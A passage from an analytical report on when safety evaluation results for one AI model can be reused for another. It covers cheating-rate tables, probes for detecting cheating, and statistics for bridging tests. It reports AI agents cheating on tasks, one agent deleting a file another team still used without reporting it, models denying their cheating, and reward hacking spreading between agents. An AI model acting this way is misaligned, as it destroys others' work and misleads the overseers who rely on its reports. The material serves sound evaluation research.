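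Capability benchmarks are a sensible test for a risk that depends on capability. If a model can't help with a cyberattack, its intentions hardly matter. The conditions cover tendencies much less well, because only the third applies to them, and it is limited to *known* differences. A cheaper model could score lower than the reference on every capability benchmark and still cheat far more often. The developer would know this only if it had looked for it, so a developer that runs fewer tests will know of fewer differences.

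Cheating on the benchmarks can also hide a new model's greater ability. Suppose the reference model passes 40% of the cyber tasks but solves only 20% honestly, while the new model passes 35%, all honestly. The new model meets the second condition because its score is lower, even though it is considerably better at the tasks. Developers could avoid this by comparing honest solve rates.

### How much cheating rates vary

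The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan, allows comparison within and between model families. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The table combines figures from both sources.

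| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

The two Google models at the extremes are 55 percentage points apart, while the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are within about 7 points of one another. Assuming that Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved like Gemini 4 Neon would have led to a far larger error than assuming that Neon behaved like GPT-6.2 Astra. The developer's name is somewhat informative, since OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least, but it isn't enough to replace a test.

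Small gaps in the table may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, about the width expected from 140 independent runs. The tracker can't isolate the effect of architecture, because the models also differ in data and training.

The ranking of model families changes with the kind of test. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A developer can't conclude from one good result that a family is safer in general.

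Most current models do seem to cheat at least sometimes, whatever their family. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. Kouremetis tested 22 models, and all but one cheated under the ordinary prompt. A new model will therefore probably cheat on some cyber tasks, but forecasting how often requires data from that model.

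Training can change safety results even when the architecture stays the same, so a shared architecture is not enough reason to assume that one model's results apply to another. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on more than 120 language models. On one base architecture, distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, reduced the score for resisting misleading changes in wording from 56.9 to 2.6 out of 100. They attribute the drop to the lack of a later training stage in which the model learns from its own outputs.

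Newer models don't reliably keep the strengths of older ones in the same family either. In most of the pairs that Deniz and colleagues examined, the newer model did worse on privacy despite improving elsewhere. GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 3.8 points above its predecessor's, but its privacy score was 21.7 points lower. Training can matter more than architecture, as it did for the image classifiers that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues studied, and two model families usually differ in both.

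### Patterns that hold across families

Although the level of a behaviour varies a great deal, the relationship between two behaviours may be more stable. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied how bad habits that models learn on one topic spread to others. They fine-tuned five language models, four transformers and a Mamba model, on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and measured how often each model gave unsafe advice on topics such as cooking and home repairs. They did the same for sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement.

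Let p be the rate of unsafe answers on the training topic and q the rate on another topic. The researchers found that

Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The constants α and β depend on the pair of topics. For example, if α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions should do so for 31% of questions about home repairs. At 84% on medicine, the prediction is 54%.

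For each of 14 combinations of habit and topics, a single line fitted all five models with an R² of at least 0.9. This is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend much on whether a model uses attention. But the fit included every model, so it doesn't show how well the line would predict a new one. When the researchers left one model out and predicted its results from the others, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice.

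Some models did not fit the shared line. For unsafe advice that spread from sports to medicine, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the others had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. The slope also depends on which layers a developer trains. In Qwen2.5-14B, training only the last three layers instead of all of them lowered the slope for unsafe advice, typically by 0.28. Two models with the same rate of unsafe advice on medical questions could therefore behave differently on other topics because of a training choice that outsiders may not know about.

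The method could reduce the number of topics a developer has to test, but using the line still requires measuring the new model on one topic, since the absolute rates varied widely between models. The models had also learned their habits from deliberately bad data, and the same lines may not apply to habits that arise by accident.

In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) give a reason to be careful with representational checks of safety. They examined 23 open models and found that the base, instruction-tuned and safeguard versions of the same model generally represented moral categories similarly, although developers train these versions to answer differently.

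They then trained four models on 251,334 human moral judgements using two methods. The first, which rewarded the right answers, raised accuracy on new judgements to between 69% and 78% but hardly changed the match between the models' representations and the human judgements. The second trained the representations directly, which greatly improved that match but changed the answers much less. A similarity check could therefore miss the change in behaviour that safety training aims for.

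On a standard set of harmful requests, the first method also made all four models comply more often, and the second made them comply less often. Three of the models were from the Qwen3 family and one was from OpenAI, and their starting compliance rates ranged from 3.3% to 26.2%. As with the bad habits, the effect of a change carried over between families better than the rate itself.

### Moving a probe to another family

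A developer could use a probe of an agent's hidden activity to warn that it may be about to cheat. The two-by-two networks from the first section show why copying a probe from one model to another can fail. Suppose the probe reads the first hidden number and flags any input that gives a value above 0.5. In the original network, it gives 1 for the input (1, 0) and 0 for the input (0, 1), so it flags only the first. In the altered network, it gives 3 and 2, so it flags both.

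Converting the probe fixes this. The original hidden activity is A⁻¹ times the altered activity, so the weights (1, 0) become (1, −2). The converted probe gives 3 − 2 = 1 and 2 − 2 = 0, as intended. For real models, a researcher has to estimate the conversion from examples. Kim and colleagues found that linear maps fail for some pairs of language models. Even a map that works on ordinary text might lose a small part of the activity that a safety probe needs.

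There is little evidence that probes transfer well between model families. The probes that Usama and Chang transferred between language models did only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome. Those probes were for correctness, so probes for deception or cheating could do better or worse.

The moral categories in the 23 open models also suggest that models can arrange the same concept differently. Li, Teng and colleagues averaged each model's activity for typical examples of care and of harm, then measured the cosine similarity between the two averages. A negative value means that the model represents care and harm as opposites. The value was positive in 18 models and negative in only five, so a tool that relies on care and harm pointing in opposite directions would fail on most of these models. Even when a separate probe was trained for each model, the best probe recovered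 only 26% of the variation in the human judgements across all ten categories.

Architecture can also change where a model stores information. In the associative recall task of Arora and colleagues, a probe that reads the value's position could detect the link between the value and its key in a transformer but miss it in most of the Mamba models, which store the link one token later.

It is usually safer to keep the labelled examples and train a new probe on the new model. The new probe needs its own test, which is difficult if cheating is rare. To show with 95% confidence that the probe misses fewer than 2% of cheating runs, researchers need to test it on about 149 of them and find that it catches every one. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs would need about 18,600 runs to produce that many. Researchers could prompt or train a model to cheat more often, but a probe that detects staged cheating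 may miss the ordinary kind.

### A bridging test

A bridging test is a short evaluation of the new model that checks whether an old result still applies. Suppose the old evaluation found no failures, and the developer wants to show that the new model's failure rate is below some ceiling. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

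p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 150 runs with no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 2%, and after 300, that it is at most 1%. The table gives exact numbers, including for a test that allows one failure.

| Ceiling on the failure rate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
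| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The developer has to choose the number of runs and the permitted number of failures in advance, because otherwise it could keep adding runs until the result looked good. Allowing one failure requires more runs but rejects fewer acceptable models. With a true failure rate of 0.5%, a model has a 47% chance of completing 149 runs without a failure, but a 67% chance of having at most one failure in 236 runs.

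Repeated runs of one scenario provide less information than the same number of separate scenarios. If m repeats of a scenario have correlation ρ, then n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 30 scenarios, five repeats of each and a correlation of 0.5, 150 runs are worth only 50, and the ceiling rises from 2% to 6%.

A test may also show no failures because it is insensitive. The developer should include a model known to fail, such as one that cheated often in the original evaluation. If that model passes too, the test can't detect the problem. People should also read a sample of the transcripts, because an automatic scorer can miss a new kind of cheating.

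### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

In a small test, finding no statistically significant difference between two models' failure rates is very weak evidence that the rates are similar. Suppose the reference model really fails in 1% of runs and the new model in 5%. If each model gets 50 runs, Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two counts, will find no significant difference about 98% of the time.

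To show that the new model isn't much worse, the developer should set a margin in advance and require the upper confidence limit of the difference in failure rates to fall below it. This takes a lot of data. If both models fail in exactly 4% of their runs, each needs about 520 runs before a one-sided 95% limit rules out an increase of 2 percentage points. For a rare failure, testing the new model against a fixed maximum failure rate is often more practical.

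Neither method provides information about situations the test leaves out. For example, testing the bracket models on a larger number of familiar strings would have tightened the confidence limit but would not have shown which models followed the wrong rule.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports a similar gap in AI agents that work together. Across 17 experiments with six frontier models, agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate do it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. At these rates, if a tenth of the agents in a deployment had a cheating neighbour, 6.2% of all agents would cheat, about three times the rate expected from a test without cheating neighbours.

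Part of a bridging test should therefore use settings that the old evaluation didn't cover, and the developer should report those results separately. An agent that will work in a team should be tested in runs where a teammate has already cheated. An agent's history may matter as much as its current task, since Vaid also found that the effect lasted. Among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no record of earlier work, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

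### When reuse is justified

Reuse makes most sense when the danger depends on capability and the new model is clearly less capable. If a thorough evaluation found that a strong model couldn't carry out an attack, a model with much lower honest scores on related tasks probably can't either, whatever its architecture. Repeating the full evaluation would take time from tests that could reveal something new. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and outside testers already can't cover everything. Gray Swan has published reports on 78 models, but its cheating results cover only 20. Work by Mukherjee and colleagues also gives some hope that researchers can predict many results from a few measurements.

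The case against reusing an evaluation result is strongest when the evaluation measures a tendency, especially a tendency to resist human control, because the result may not be reliable even for the original model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. If it has, models from two families could both pass for reasons unrelated to how they would act elsewhere. Reusing the result therefore means assuming both that the evaluation was sound for the first model and that its result holds for the second family.

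For capability, the Code's approach seems reasonable if developers remove cheating from the scores and leave a wide margin. For tendencies, the evidence supports testing every new model, including new models in the same family. A few hundred automated runs take little effort, and skipping them risks an error as large as the gap between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The case for skipping them would be stronger if researchers could predict an untested family's cheating rate from information available before the test, and be right across several releases.
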